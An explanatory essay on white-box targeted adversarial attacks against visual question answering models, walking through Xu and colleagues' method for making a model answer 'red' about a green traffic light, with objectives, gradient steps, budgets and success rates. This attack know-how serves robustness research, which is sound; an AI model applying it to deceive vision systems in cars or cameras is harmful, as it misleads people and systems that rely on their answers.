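# White-box targeted attacks on visual question answering: making a model give a false answer about a traffic light

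## Visual question answering, adversarial images and what the attacker knows

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a question about it in ordinary language, such as "What color is the traffic light?", and returns an answer, such as "green". In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) slightly altered a photograph of a green traffic light so that a leading VQA model answered "red". They judged the change invisible. The altered photograph is an adversarial image, which is an image deliberately changed, within a set limit, to make a model give a wrong output.

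### From the question to the answer

The VQA models of 2017 were classifiers. One of the models that Xu and colleagues attacked, MCB, had won the 2016 VQA challenge. To answer the traffic-light question, MCB uses an image encoder (a ResNet convolutional network) to turn the photograph into feature vectors, each a list of numbers describing one region of the picture. An LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, turns the question into another vector. MCB then combines the image and question vectors, a step called fusion, by approximating their outer product. This is the table made by multiplying every number in the image vector by every number in the question vector.

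The model uses this combination to compute one attention weight per region. The weights should be large over the traffic light and small over sky and road. The model then takes the weighted sum of the region vectors and combines it with the question again. A last layer produces 3,000 scores, called logits, one for each of the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model returns the most probable answer. The model answers "green" if that word has the highest logit, so an attacker who wants "red" must make its logit higher than those of "green" and the other 2,998 answers. The attacker cannot make the model give an answer outside this list, because the model only scores answers on it.

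Today, a VQA model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which generates its answer as text. An image encoder again turns the picture into vectors, typically one for each small square patch. A further layer maps these into the space that a language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. In the most common design, the image vectors and question tokens form one sequence, and the language model's attention layers relate "traffic light" to the patches that show it, without a separate fusion step. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, selects one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The answer may be "Green", "The traffic light is green." or a paragraph about the junction.

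Moving from a classifier to a VLM changes the attacker's target more than the method. A classifier's false answer is one entry in a list, while a VLM's is a string of tokens, and the attacker tries to raise the probability of each token given the ones before it. Someone also has to decide whether an answer like "It looks red to me" counts as a success. The attack needs only that the logits depend on the pixel values through a chain of differentiable operations, which is true of both designs.

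### A short history

Adversarial attacks are older than VQA. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace early instances to 1988, and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. For deep networks, the usual starting point is *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign that label while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. This optimisation problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label (a number that falls as the label becomes more probable), adjusting the weighting until the label flipped. They used this method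 to make AlexNet, an image classifier, label a series of pictures "ostrich" that it had recognised correctly before the change.

Their comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an adversarial change with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought a network's accuracy down to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits.

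Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then showed how much a model's apparent robustness depends on the strength of the attack. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, since a better attack may exist. They also found that the choice of objective, the quantity the attacker minimises, can dramatically change the outcome.

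### Why the gradient is enough

Training a network means computing how the loss changes with the parameters while the images stay fixed. The attacker swaps the roles. The parameters stay fixed, and the same algorithm, backpropagation, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. Write x for the image, L for the loss on the answer "red", and gᵢ for the derivative of L with respect to the i-th pixel value. For a small change δ,

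L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

Each pixel value has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can choose each change separately. To make "red" more probable, the attacker lowers the value where gᵢ is positive and raises it where gᵢ is negative. If no value may move by more than ε, the best change under this approximation is δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ), and one backward pass through the network computes all the signs. This is the targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their formula has a plus sign because it raises the loss on the correct answer.

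Goodfellow and colleagues explain that changes too small to see can move an answer because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Suppose every gᵢ has the same size m. If all the changes go the right way, the loss falls by 150,528 · εm. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is εm times the square root of 150,528, or about 388 · εm. The chosen change is therefore about 388 times as effective as noise of the same size. Real gradients are uneven and real networks are only roughly linear, but the argument fits the comparison with noise in the digit experiment. It also fits a demonstration in which a shift the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph.

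The approximation holds only near the starting image. After a large step the gradient is out of date, and the usual remedy is to take many small steps and compute it afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), as the standard test. In its targeted form each step is

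xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(g(xₜ)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge of it. With a cap of 8, a pixel value that starts at 120 can wander between 112 and 128 and no further. For small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset Mądry and colleagues used a cap of 8, evidently on the 0–255 scale, and seven steps of 2. Seven such steps could cover a distance of 14, so the projection has real work to do.

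The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to withstand attacks, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The one-step method reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better. They acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated images with much higher loss. Their evidence comes from classifiers with ten classes and no question to read, so it would need to be tested on VQA models.

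### The attacker's knowledge, goal and access

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, wants and can alter. In NIST's terms, an adversarial image is part of an evasion attack, which changes the input to a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack interferes with training. The term "evasion" clearly fits VQA models that work as classifiers. It fits VLMs less clearly, because Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive from generative AI and their index lists evasion only under predictive AI. (Since June 2025, NIST's web page for their report has carried a notice of an error on one page of the index.) However, they note that generative models can perform predictive tasks, and naming the colour of a traffic light is surely one.

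Attacks are classified mainly as white-box or black-box, depending on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute the gradients described above. The general NIST definition, from Vassilev and colleagues, also requires knowledge of the training data, so someone with the parameters but not the data would count as "gray-box". When they discuss evasion attacks, however, they mention only architecture and parameters. Most of the literature uses "white-box" in this way, and computing the gradients requires nothing else.

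A black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and observe its outputs. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from many slightly different queries. If it returns only a final answer, the attacker can search along the boundary between two answers, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also make an adversarial image on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one, an approach called transfer.

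Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. That is fair for a model behind a company's interface, but white-box attacks are more practical than this suggests when a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads such a VLM has everything a white-box attack requires, and may also use it as a substitute when attacking a model they cannot inspect.

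An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so if a classifier has 3,000 possible answers and one is correct, any of the other 2,999 counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only with the answer chosen beforehand. In VQA the attacker fixes a question and the false answer to it, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives that answer. The rate depends on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label and the hardest, and a single success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these cases it resembles. If a traffic light is green, a later check could catch the false answer "blue", while "red" is a plausible answer with consequences.

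Access concerns where an attacker can make the change. An attacker who can edit the image file can set each pixel value exactly. The problem is much harder with access only to the physical scene, because the change has to survive distance, angle, lighting and the limits of the camera. Access is independent of knowledge, so someone may have every parameter of a model but no way to alter the files it receives. The 2017 attack was white-box and targeted, and it changed the image file.

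The attacker does not need to alter the question in any of these cases. An intact question does not necessarily protect the model, even though it names the object to look at. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining several kinds of input does not by itself make a model robust, and that changing only one kind can be effective across a wide range of tasks.

### How large a change

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen distance. Two measures are usual for attacks on VQA models. The PGD example uses the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any pixel value. The other measure, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), is the square root of the mean squared change across all N values in the image. Carlini and Wagner describe the ordinary Euclidean distance, L2, as "root-mean-square", but strictly the RMSE is L2 divided by √N, which makes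 it comparable between images of different sizes. Papers also use different pixel scales, and a cap of 8 on the 0–255 scale is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If no value changes by more than 8, the RMSE cannot exceed 8, because the mean of the squared changes cannot exceed 64. The RMSE reaches 8 only if every value changes by the full 8.

The reverse does not hold, because a small RMSE does not guarantee that the largest change is small. Suppose the lit lamp in the same 224 by 224 pixel image fills a square of 8 by 8 pixels. Changing that square from pure green (0, 255, 0) to pure red (255, 0, 0), with the rest of the image left alone, changes two values by 255 in each of the 64 pixels. The squared changes add up to 64 × 2 × 255², or 8,323,200. Dividing by the image's 150,528 values gives about 55.3, and the square root of that is about 7.4. The new image is within an RMSE budget of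 8, yet its largest change is 255, the maximum possible. It also shows a red light, so a model that answers "red" is correct.

An RMSE budget alone therefore cannot guarantee that the altered picture still shows what the original did, so someone has to look at it. A cap of 8 on the largest change rules out this trick, since a lamp value of 255 could fall no lower than 247. But the cap still only approximates what people notice. Carlini and Wagner remark that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

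## The 2017 experiment: a green light answered as red

Xu and colleagues first released their experiment in September 2017 under another title, *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?* "Visual Turing test" was a nickname for VQA, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its answers to questions. The paper's first figure shows the traffic-light example.

The paper named driving and smart homes as uses for VQA models, but the experiment involved neither a car nor a home camera. The figure is therefore evidence only about the model's answer, and separate tests would be needed to establish whether a car would act on it. The mistake shown is the milder of the two possible ones, since a car that relied on the answer would stop at a green light rather than drive through a red one.

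### What changed before publication

The version published in 2018 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, omits the traffic-light figure and the threat-model section. Xu and colleagues kept the same attack method but narrowed their claims to an "online (non-physical) setting" in which the attacker has full access to the model.

Xu and colleagues centred the paper on a different question, whether a model that works out where to look is harder to fool. Other researchers had found that adversarial images made for classifiers did not fool the best object detectors, which have to find an object as well as name it. VQA models do something similar with attention. Xu and colleagues also attacked DenseCap, a model that draws boxes around parts of a picture and writes a caption for each box. They designed the attack to change the captions without moving the boxes. In one altered picture, DenseCap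 still found the plates but captioned all of them "a window on a building".

The published paper still includes one road sign example. Asked "What does this sign say?" about a photograph of a stop sign, both VQA models answered "stop" for the original photograph and "one way" for the altered one. Their attention also moved from the stop sign to a street sign in the same picture. Xu and colleagues suggest that the street sign drew the attention because, like a one-way sign, it is a long rectangular metal plate. This is only a plausible guess, since they base it on the attention maps of a few images. The shift itself is less surprising, because the attention weights and the answer both depend on the pixel values, so an attacker who controls the pixels can change both.

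### What the attacker knows and wants

In the 2017 threat model, the attacker knows the visual question answering model completely and picks the false answer in advance, and the model has no defence.

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Carlini and Wagner made the same assumption and called it "conservative and realistic", because an attacker who can only send queries to a model can train a substitute and attack that. Xu and colleagues give a related argument in the supplement to the published paper. Of 100 adversarial images made for one of their two VQA models, 79 also worked on the other, and 60 of 100 worked in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the image encoder that the two models share, so the figures may not hold for a model with a different encoder. They obtained full knowledge of both models easily, by downloading one trained model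 from a website and writing to the developers of the other.

The second assumption, that the model is undefended, reflects the state of the field at the time. Xu and colleagues note that almost all the defences proposed by then had later failed. An undefended model is also a practical starting point, because when an attack on a defended model fails, researchers can't tell whether the defence stopped it or the model was already hard to fool. The drawback is that the success rates describe only undefended models.

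The 2017 paper illustrates the choice of answer with the question "Is there a stop sign in front of the car?" If there is one, an attacker who wants the car to drive on needs the answer "no", because software that expects "yes" or "no" could discard any other wrong answer.

The attacker therefore fixes a target pair, which consists of a question Q and a false answer t. Writing x₀ for the original photograph and f for the model, the attacker looks for an image x such that

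f(x, Q) = t and d(x, x₀) ≤ B

where d is the RMSE distance and B is the perturbation budget. The definition contains one question, word for word. It makes no demand on how the model answers any other question about the altered image, or even the same question in other words.

### One fixed network and one built for each question

Xu and colleagues attacked two models that had similar scores on the VQA benchmark but very different structures. MCB, described above, sends every question through the same layers. N2NMN uses the question to predict a layout, a plan for connecting small networks called modules. It then assembles the network and runs the image through it. For the traffic-light question, one module might locate the traffic light and the next might name its colour. A question that begins "How many" would need a different layout.

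N2NMN's layout depends on the question, so the attacker no longer faces one fixed network, and Xu and colleagues thought this might help protect it against attacks. There is reason to expect little protection, however, because the attacker doesn't change the question. The network for "What color is the traffic light?" therefore stays the same throughout the attack and, once assembled, is as open to backpropagation as MCB. N2NMN was slightly more resilient, but Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to its stronger language prior, the tendency to give answers that usually go with the question.

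The comparison does not isolate the effect of model structure. MCB was trained on Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated images, as well as the VQA dataset, while N2NMN was trained only on the VQA dataset. Both models also get their image features from the same trained ResNet-152 network, so an attack that corrupts those features can hurt both, even though the models process them differently.

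### The three parts of the objective

Xu and colleagues combine the two conditions in one number that the attacker makes as small as possible. With the loss on an answer written out as minus the logarithm of its probability, this objective is

ξ(x) = −log Pₜ + λ₁ · [p ≠ t] · (τ + log Pₚ) + λ₂ · max(0, d(x, x₀) − B + ε)

Here t is the target answer, "red", and p is the model's current answer. Pₜ and Pₚ are the probabilities of these answers for the image x and the fixed question. The bracket [p ≠ t] is 1 when the current answer differs from the target and 0 when they match. All logarithms are natural. In this formula, ε is a small safety margin, not the cap on each pixel value that it denoted in the fast gradient sign method.

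| Symbol | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | perturbation budget (RMSE, on the 0–255 scale) | 20 |
| ε | safety margin inside the budget | 2 |
| λ₁ | weight of the penalty on the current wrong answer | 1 |
| λ₂ | weight of the distance term | 10 |
| τ | constant, the logarithm of the number of answers | about 8.0 for 3,000 answers |

The first part, −log Pₜ, is the target loss. It is about 3.0 when "red" has a probability of 5%, about 0.7 at 50%, and approaches zero as the probability approaches 100%.

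The second part penalises the model's current answer, p, when it isn't "red". While the model answers "green", this part grows with the probability of "green", so the attacker gains by lowering that probability. The attack recomputes p at every step. If "yellow" becomes more probable than "green" before "red" does, the penalty applies to "yellow" instead. Once "red" is the most probable answer, the second part vanishes and only the target loss and the distance term remain.

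The constant τ keeps the second part from becoming negative, and the first of the paper's two theorems shows that τ = log K is enough for a model with K possible answers. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the most probable answer, p, must have a probability of at least 1/K. This means log Pₚ is at least −log K, and adding log K gives a number that is zero or more. With K = 3,000, τ is 8.006. It does not affect the direction of any step, because the derivative of a constant is zero, but the second theorem depends on it.

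The third part, which handles the budget, is exactly zero up to a distance of 18 when B = 20 and ε = 2. Beyond that it rises by 10 for each further unit, reaching 20 at a distance of 20. An image at distance 3 is therefore equally good under this part as one at distance 17. Xu and colleagues intended this because they wanted the highest possible probability for the target answer and saw no reason to prefer a smaller change once the change was small enough.

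### Why the first two parts amount to a logit margin

With λ₁ = 1 the first two parts simplify. Let zᵢ be the logit of answer i, and let S be the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the answers. The softmax function sets Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/S, so as long as the model gives a wrong answer,

−log Pₜ = log S − zₜ

τ + log Pₚ = τ + zₚ − log S

In the sum, log S cancels:

−log Pₜ + τ + log Pₚ = (zₚ − zₜ) + τ

The term zₚ − zₜ is the logit margin, or how far the current answer leads the target. Suppose "green" has a probability of 90% and "red" 5%. The target loss is 3.00 and the penalty is 8.01 − 0.11 = 7.90, for a total of 10.90. The margin is ln(90/5) = 2.89, and adding τ = 8.01 gives the same total. If the attack changes the probabilities to 40% for "green" and 35% for "red", the margin falls to 0.13 and the total to 8.14.

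Because log S cancels, the gradient of the margin involves only two logits, and each step pushes down only the most probable rival answer. The gradient of the target loss alone involves every logit, so it pushes down all the rival answers, each in proportion to its probability. The difference is small when "green" holds 90% of the probability, since nearly all of the push would go to "green" anyway. It matters more when several answers share the probability. For any other value of λ₁, a multiple of log S remains, and the gradient again involves every logit.

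The objective drops suddenly when "red" overtakes "green". When the two are equally probable, the margin is zero and the first two parts of the objective add up to 8.0. Once "red" leads, the penalty disappears and only −log Pₜ remains, which is 0.8 if each answer has a probability of 45%. The drop does not harm the method, which follows gradients and never compares values of the objective. From then on, the attack raises the probability of "red" at the expense of all the other answers.

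### A run of the algorithm

The attack starts with random noise. Xu and colleagues add to the photograph a change drawn from a uniform distribution between −20 and 20. They then repeat the same few operations up to 1,000 times:

1. Put the question to the model with the current image and note the answer p.
2. If p is the target answer and at least 50 rounds have passed, stop and return the image.
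3. Otherwise compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixel values, using the p just found, and change the image so as to lower the objective.

If the attack has not succeeded after 1,000 rounds, it returns its last image and counts as a failure. A single run can get stuck at an image that any small change would make worse, even though a better image exists further away. Xu and colleagues therefore followed Carlini and Wagner in running the whole procedure from several random starting points and keeping the best result.

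They tried three standard optimisation methods for the update in the third operation, and Adam always had the highest success rate. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square for each pixel value, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This makes each step roughly the size of the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. The learning rate was 1.0, so a pixel value moves by about one unit on the 0–255 scale in a round, and by less when its gradient keeps changing sign.

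The rule about 50 rounds affects how confident the false answer is. If "red" becomes the most probable answer in round 10, the attack has another 40 rounds to raise its probability, but if that happens only in round 300, the attack stops at once, perhaps with "red" only narrowly ahead. For this reason alone, easy targets should end up with more confident false answers than hard ones.

### How it differs from Carlini and Wagner's attack

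Xu and colleagues ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same models for comparison. In the symbols used above, its objective is

max(0, zₚ − zₜ) + 0.1 · d(x, x₀)

The supplement prints the two losses behind the first term in the opposite order, which would make the term max(0, zₜ − zₚ). Since p is the answer with the highest logit, this term would always be zero, and minimising the rest would give back the original photograph. But the comparison attack succeeded in more than nine out of ten attempts, so the mistake is almost certainly in the printed formula, not the program.

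Both attacks reduce the same logit margin until the target answer, "red", scores highest. Xu and colleagues note that, with λ₁ = 1, the first two parts of their loss are equivalent to the best of Carlini and Wagner's loss functions. (Elsewhere in the supplement they say this of the target loss alone, which cannot be right, because that loss still contains log S.) The attacks differ in how they treat distance and in what they do once "red" scores highest.

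In the comparison attack, every unit of distance adds 0.1 to the objective. Once "red" leads, the first term is zero and only the distance is left to reduce, so the steps move the image back towards the original until "red" only just wins. In the 2017 attack, distance adds nothing until it exceeds 18, and the target loss keeps raising the probability of "red" after the answer has changed. This should produce more confident false answers, and Xu and colleagues found that it did. The target answer had a probability above 0.7 in almost all of 100 hand-picked cases, while the comparison attack gave clearly lower probabilities.

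This does not show that the new attack is stronger for a given amount of change to the image. It may use all the change it is allowed to raise confidence, whereas the older attack accepts lower confidence to stay close to the original. A fair comparison would measure the probabilities at equal distance, or the distances at equal probability. Xu and colleagues report one average distance for their adversarial images, without separate figures for the two attacks. The difference in confidence may not matter to an attacker who only needs the word "red", but it would matter if the system ignored answers below some level of confidence.

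A smaller difference is how the attacks keep pixel values between 0 and 255. The comparison attack replaces each value with 255 · (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjusts w, which keeps the value in range because the hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1. The printed version of the 2017 algorithm has no such step, so a value of 250 could rise to 265, which an 8-bit image file cannot hold. Whoever saves the image has to reduce such values to 255 and round the rest to whole numbers. Rounding changes a value by at most half a unit, which is small compared with the attack's changes, but the attacker should still ask the model the question again using the saved file.

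### What the distance theorem guarantees

A penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them. If breaking the budget made "red" much more probable, the objective might be lower outside the budget than inside it. The paper's second theorem states when this cannot happen. The image with the lowest possible objective lies within the budget if

λ₂ · ε > −log Pₜ(x₀) + λ₁ · τ

where Pₜ(x₀) is the probability that the model gives the target answer for the original photograph.

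The proof compares any image outside the budget with the unaltered photograph. Outside the budget, the distance is more than B, so the third part of the objective is more than λ₂ · ε. The first part is never negative, and the constant τ keeps the second from being negative, so the whole objective is also more than λ₂ · ε. For the unaltered photograph, the distance and the third part are both zero, the first part is −log Pₜ(x₀), and the second is at most λ₁ · τ. If the condition holds, the unaltered photograph has a lower objective than every image outside the budget, so none of those images can be the minimum.

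With the values in the table, λ₂ · ε = 20 and λ₁ · τ = 8.006. The guarantee holds if the initial target loss is below 11.99, which is equivalent to an initial target probability above about 6.2 in a million. A uniform distribution over 3,000 answers would give each a probability of 333 in a million, more than fifty times the threshold. "Red" is a common answer to questions about colour, and even if the model gave it a probability of only one in a thousand for the green light, the loss would be 6.9 and the condition would hold. A target that makes no sense for the question could have an initial probability below the threshold.

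The real limit is slightly looser than the stated one. For the unaltered photograph, the first two parts add up to the logit margin plus τ, as shown above, so a starting margin below about 12 is enough. This means "green" can start out up to about 160,000 times as probable as "red". The theorem does not cover targets that fail this test, so an attack on one may still stay within the budget.

In the main text of the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues set ε by the formula (−log Pₜ(x₀) + λ₁τ)/λ₂, whereas in the supplement they fix it at 2. The two agree at the threshold, where the formula gives (11.99 + 8.01)/10 = 2. For a target with an initial probability of 5%, the formula gives 1.1, which leaves a little more room before the penalty begins. For a very improbable target, it gives more than 2, so the penalty begins sooner, but the guarantee holds for every target.

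The theorem applies to the image with the lowest possible objective, which the algorithm may never find. The algorithm stops at the first success after 50 rounds, checking the answer but not the distance, so the theorem does not prove that the returned images are within the budget. Xu and colleagues rely instead on their observation that, with these settings, the finished images did not activate the distance penalty. They add that even an active penalty would stay small enough to keep an image within the limit. Measuring the distance of each finished image would settle the matter and take very little computation.

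### Does the altered picture look unchanged?

An RMSE limit of 20 is 7.8% of the full range of pixel values, which is large compared with the cap of 8 in the PGD example above. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues report that the average distance of their adversarial images was below 10. This is less than half the limit, though it may still be above 8, the highest RMSE that a cap of 8 permits. The 2017 version did not give this average. The average also does not show how large the largest changes were or how much the traffic-light picture was changed.

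The reported figure is hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm. If the starting noise is drawn separately for each pixel value from between −20 and 20, its RMSE is 20 divided by the square root of 3, or about 11.5. The attack would then start further from the original than its finished images are on average. The distance term cannot have reduced that distance, because it is zero below 18. Perhaps the average includes images from the comparison attack, which does favour small distances, or the program drew weaker noise than the description suggests. Either way, the figure is poor evidence of how much change the method itself needs.

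As the repainted lamp above showed, an RMSE budget also permits plainly visible changes. Here, an attack could repaint a square of up to 19 by 19 pixels before the objective penalized distance. Nothing suggests that Xu and colleagues' attack made such a concentrated change, and the gradient usually spreads the change over much of the picture. Spread evenly, a change of this size is most likely to show as faint grain in smooth areas such as sky, and it is easy to miss among leaves or gravel. Its visibility also depends on the size of the display and how closely someone looks.

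Xu and colleagues judged the images by eye. In the supplement, they call the altered images "visually similar" to the originals and say the two are hard to tell apart. This is more careful than claiming the change is invisible, and readers can check it only against small reproductions on a page. They also say that adversarial images made from one photograph for different DenseCap captions look identical to each other. This doesn't show that the altered images look like the original, since they could all share the same faint grain.

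The researchers ran no study with human viewers, so the claim that the green light looks unchanged rests on their own judgement. *Attend and Attack* (2018), a follow-up on a different VQA model, used the model's attention maps to direct the attack while keeping the changes very minor, and it proposed an evaluation metric that takes the added noise into account. With such a metric, an attack that needs heavy noise scores lower than one that needs very little. But calculating the amount of noise cannot replace a test with viewers.

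*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested adversarial images on people. The images transfer strongly from one computer vision model to another and were made with models adapted to match the first stages of human vision. They influenced how people classified them when time was short. The study neither confirms nor refutes the claim about the traffic light, because it did not use Xu and colleagues' pictures and it measured whether people were misled, not whether they noticed a change. It does show that researchers cannot assume people will answer correctly when they see an image only briefly.

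To test whether the change to the traffic-light picture is invisible, researchers would have to show viewers the altered copy next to the original and ask them to pick it out. They would also have to ask viewers who see only the altered copy what colour the light is. If these viewers say "green", the model's "red" is an error even if the grain is visible. The attack depends mainly on this second result, because a person checking a camera image normally has no clean copy to compare it with.

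## Which false answers the 2017 attack could and could not force

Besides the traffic light example, Xu and colleagues ran the attack on tens of thousands of other combinations of photograph, question and false answer. Its success depended far more on the false answer than on the photograph. The attack could force nearly any answer that suited the question, but hardly any others.

| Test | Attempts per model | Success on MCB | Success on N2NMN |
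|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked plausible answers | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Common question-answer pairs | 15,000 | 98.1–98.2% | 98.4–98.5% |
| Rare question-answer pairs | 15,000 | 91.2–92.1% | 90.0–93.8% |
| Ten pairs on 5,000 photographs | 50,000 | nine pairs always, one never | nine pairs always, one never |
| Answers of the wrong type | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

The ranges cover the five photographs from which the attack started.

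### Plausible answers

For the hand-picked test, Xu and colleagues drew 100 photographs at random and chose a question for each that both models answered correctly, replacing any photograph for which they found no such question. They then picked a plausible wrong answer, such as "phone" for a man holding a racket or "bus" for a train. Their attack and their version of Carlini and Wagner's both succeeded every time on both models. A hundred successes are still compatible with a true rate of about 97%, and the result holds only for undefended models that receive the altered file directly. Of all the tests, this one is closest to the traffic-light case, because the target answer is plausible and someone has checked that it is false.

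The larger tests lack that check. Xu and colleagues combined questions and photographs without checking that they matched, so a model might be asked which room a street scene showed. Some target answers were also true. One of the ten pairs in the 50,000-attempt test was "Is it raining?" with the answer "no", which is correct for most photographs and was probably often the model's answer before the attack. In the 2017 version, *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?*, the researchers acknowledge the problem and use the large sets mainly to look for failures. A success in those sets shows that the attacker can get the target answer, but not always that the attacker has deceived the model.

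### What the 94–96% is an average of

The published paper gives one success rate for each photograph, based on 6,000 question-answer pairs. The rates range from 94.7% to 95.2% for MCB and from 94.3% to 96.2% for N2NMN. Carlini and Wagner's attack did 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points worse on every photograph.

The main text of the published paper describes the 6,000 pairs as randomly selected, but the 2017 version describes two sets of 3,000. The common set contains the 1,000 most frequent questions in the training data, each with its three most frequent answers. The rare set contains the 1,000 least frequent questions, each with its three least frequent answers, excluding answers that occurred fewer than three times. Many of the excluded answers were typing errors, such as "kitten" for "kitchen". Averaging the results for the two sets gives all twenty published rates, up to rounding. For MCB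 and the first photograph, for example, 98.17% and 91.17% average to the published 94.67%. The overall rate therefore depends on the equal mix of common and rare targets.

The scoring also affects the success rates, because an attempt counted as a success only if the model gave exactly the target answer. In one case the target was "to left" and both models answered "left", which Xu and colleagues counted as a failure. In another, the target was "navy" and N2NMN answered "military". They conclude that their rates understate how well the attack works, and for targets like these they are right. But targets that were already true before the attack inflate the rates, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

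### The photograph hardly matters

Most pairs succeeded from all five photographs or from none, which suggests that the photograph did not usually decide the outcome. Of the 3,000 rare pairs on MCB, 88.9% succeeded from all five and 6.0%, or 180 pairs, from none. The average failure rate for these pairs was about 8.3%. If failures had fallen at random, only about one pair in 250,000 would have failed all five times.

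Five photographs are a small sample, so Xu and colleagues also took ten pairs of question and target answer and attacked 5,000 photographs with each. For each model, nine pairs succeeded on every photograph, but the exception differed between the models. For MCB, the question asked why a girl with something in each hand was standing in a room. The model never gave the target answer, "playing wii", and mostly answered "yes". For N2NMN, the question was "Who manufactured this plane?" and the target was "japan", but the model mostly answered "china". (The 2017 version mentions one success in the 5,000 attempts, while the published paper mentions none.) The pair that failed on each model succeeded on the other, so neither target is impossible in itself. The obstacle must lie in what each model has learned about the question.

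### The language prior

Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to the language prior, which comes from regularities in the training data. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions in the original VQA dataset that begin "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those that begin "How many". A model can score well on such questions while making little use of the picture. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) found that a large share of wrong answers to "how many" questions were 2, 1 or 3, which are also the most common correct answers.

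MCB had this weakness before anyone attacked it. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) describes a test in which an ensemble of MCB models had to recognise seven common sports. The ensemble performed much better when the question changed from "What are they doing?" to "What are they playing?", and better still with "What sport are they playing?" The task was the same each time, but the later wordings narrowed the likely answers.

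Xu and colleagues tested the prior's effect on the attack with 100 questions of five types, beginning "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" and "Where". They gave each question a target answer that belonged to another type. "Silver", for instance, suits a question about colour but not one about number. They paired each question with five photographs, so the success rates of 7.8% and 4.6% correspond to 39 and 23 successes in 500 attempts. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 34 and 19 times.

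The success rate falls from over 90% for rare pairs to under 8%. The rare answers had occurred at least a few times in training, so a few examples may be enough for the attack to force an answer. The test cannot show whether the mismatch in meaning itself matters, because answers of the wrong type also rarely or never followed the question in training. Testing a sensible answer that never occurred, such as "lilac" for a traffic light, would help separate the two explanations.

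### A failed target is not a correct answer

In the published paper, one failed attack left the model with an answer that made no sense for the question. The question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target was "partly". After the attack, MCB's most probable answers were "yes" (4.2%), "middle" (4.1%), "on wall" (4.0%), "left" (3.1%) and "background" (2.5%), none of which is an animal. The prior had kept "partly" from winning, but in an untargeted attack this result would have counted as a success. The answer "yes" to why the girl is standing in the room also makes no sense, and it would have counted too. The 2017 version's claim that a model always gives an answer that makes sense for the question is therefore too strong.

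The nearly equal probabilities fit the attack's objective, which lowers the probability of whichever non-target answer is currently most likely. Each time one of these answers drops, another replaces it, and the target never becomes the model's top answer.

MCB's structure suggests one way in which a target could be out of reach. If we ignore some normalisation steps, the logit of answer i is roughly

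zᵢ ≈ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(Q) · vⱼ

Here v is the weighted sum of the region vectors, and the coefficients c depend on the trained parameters and the question Q. The attacker can change v by changing the pixels but cannot change the coefficients. Suppose that, for the question about the animal, each coefficient for "partly" is the average of those for "yes" and "middle". The logit of "partly" is then halfway between the other two for any image, so it can never be the highest. Training does little to prevent this, because "partly" is never the right answer to this question. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Alternatively, the target might be reachable only with a larger change to the image or a better search, although they tried several other attack methods on the failing pairs of their main test and none worked.

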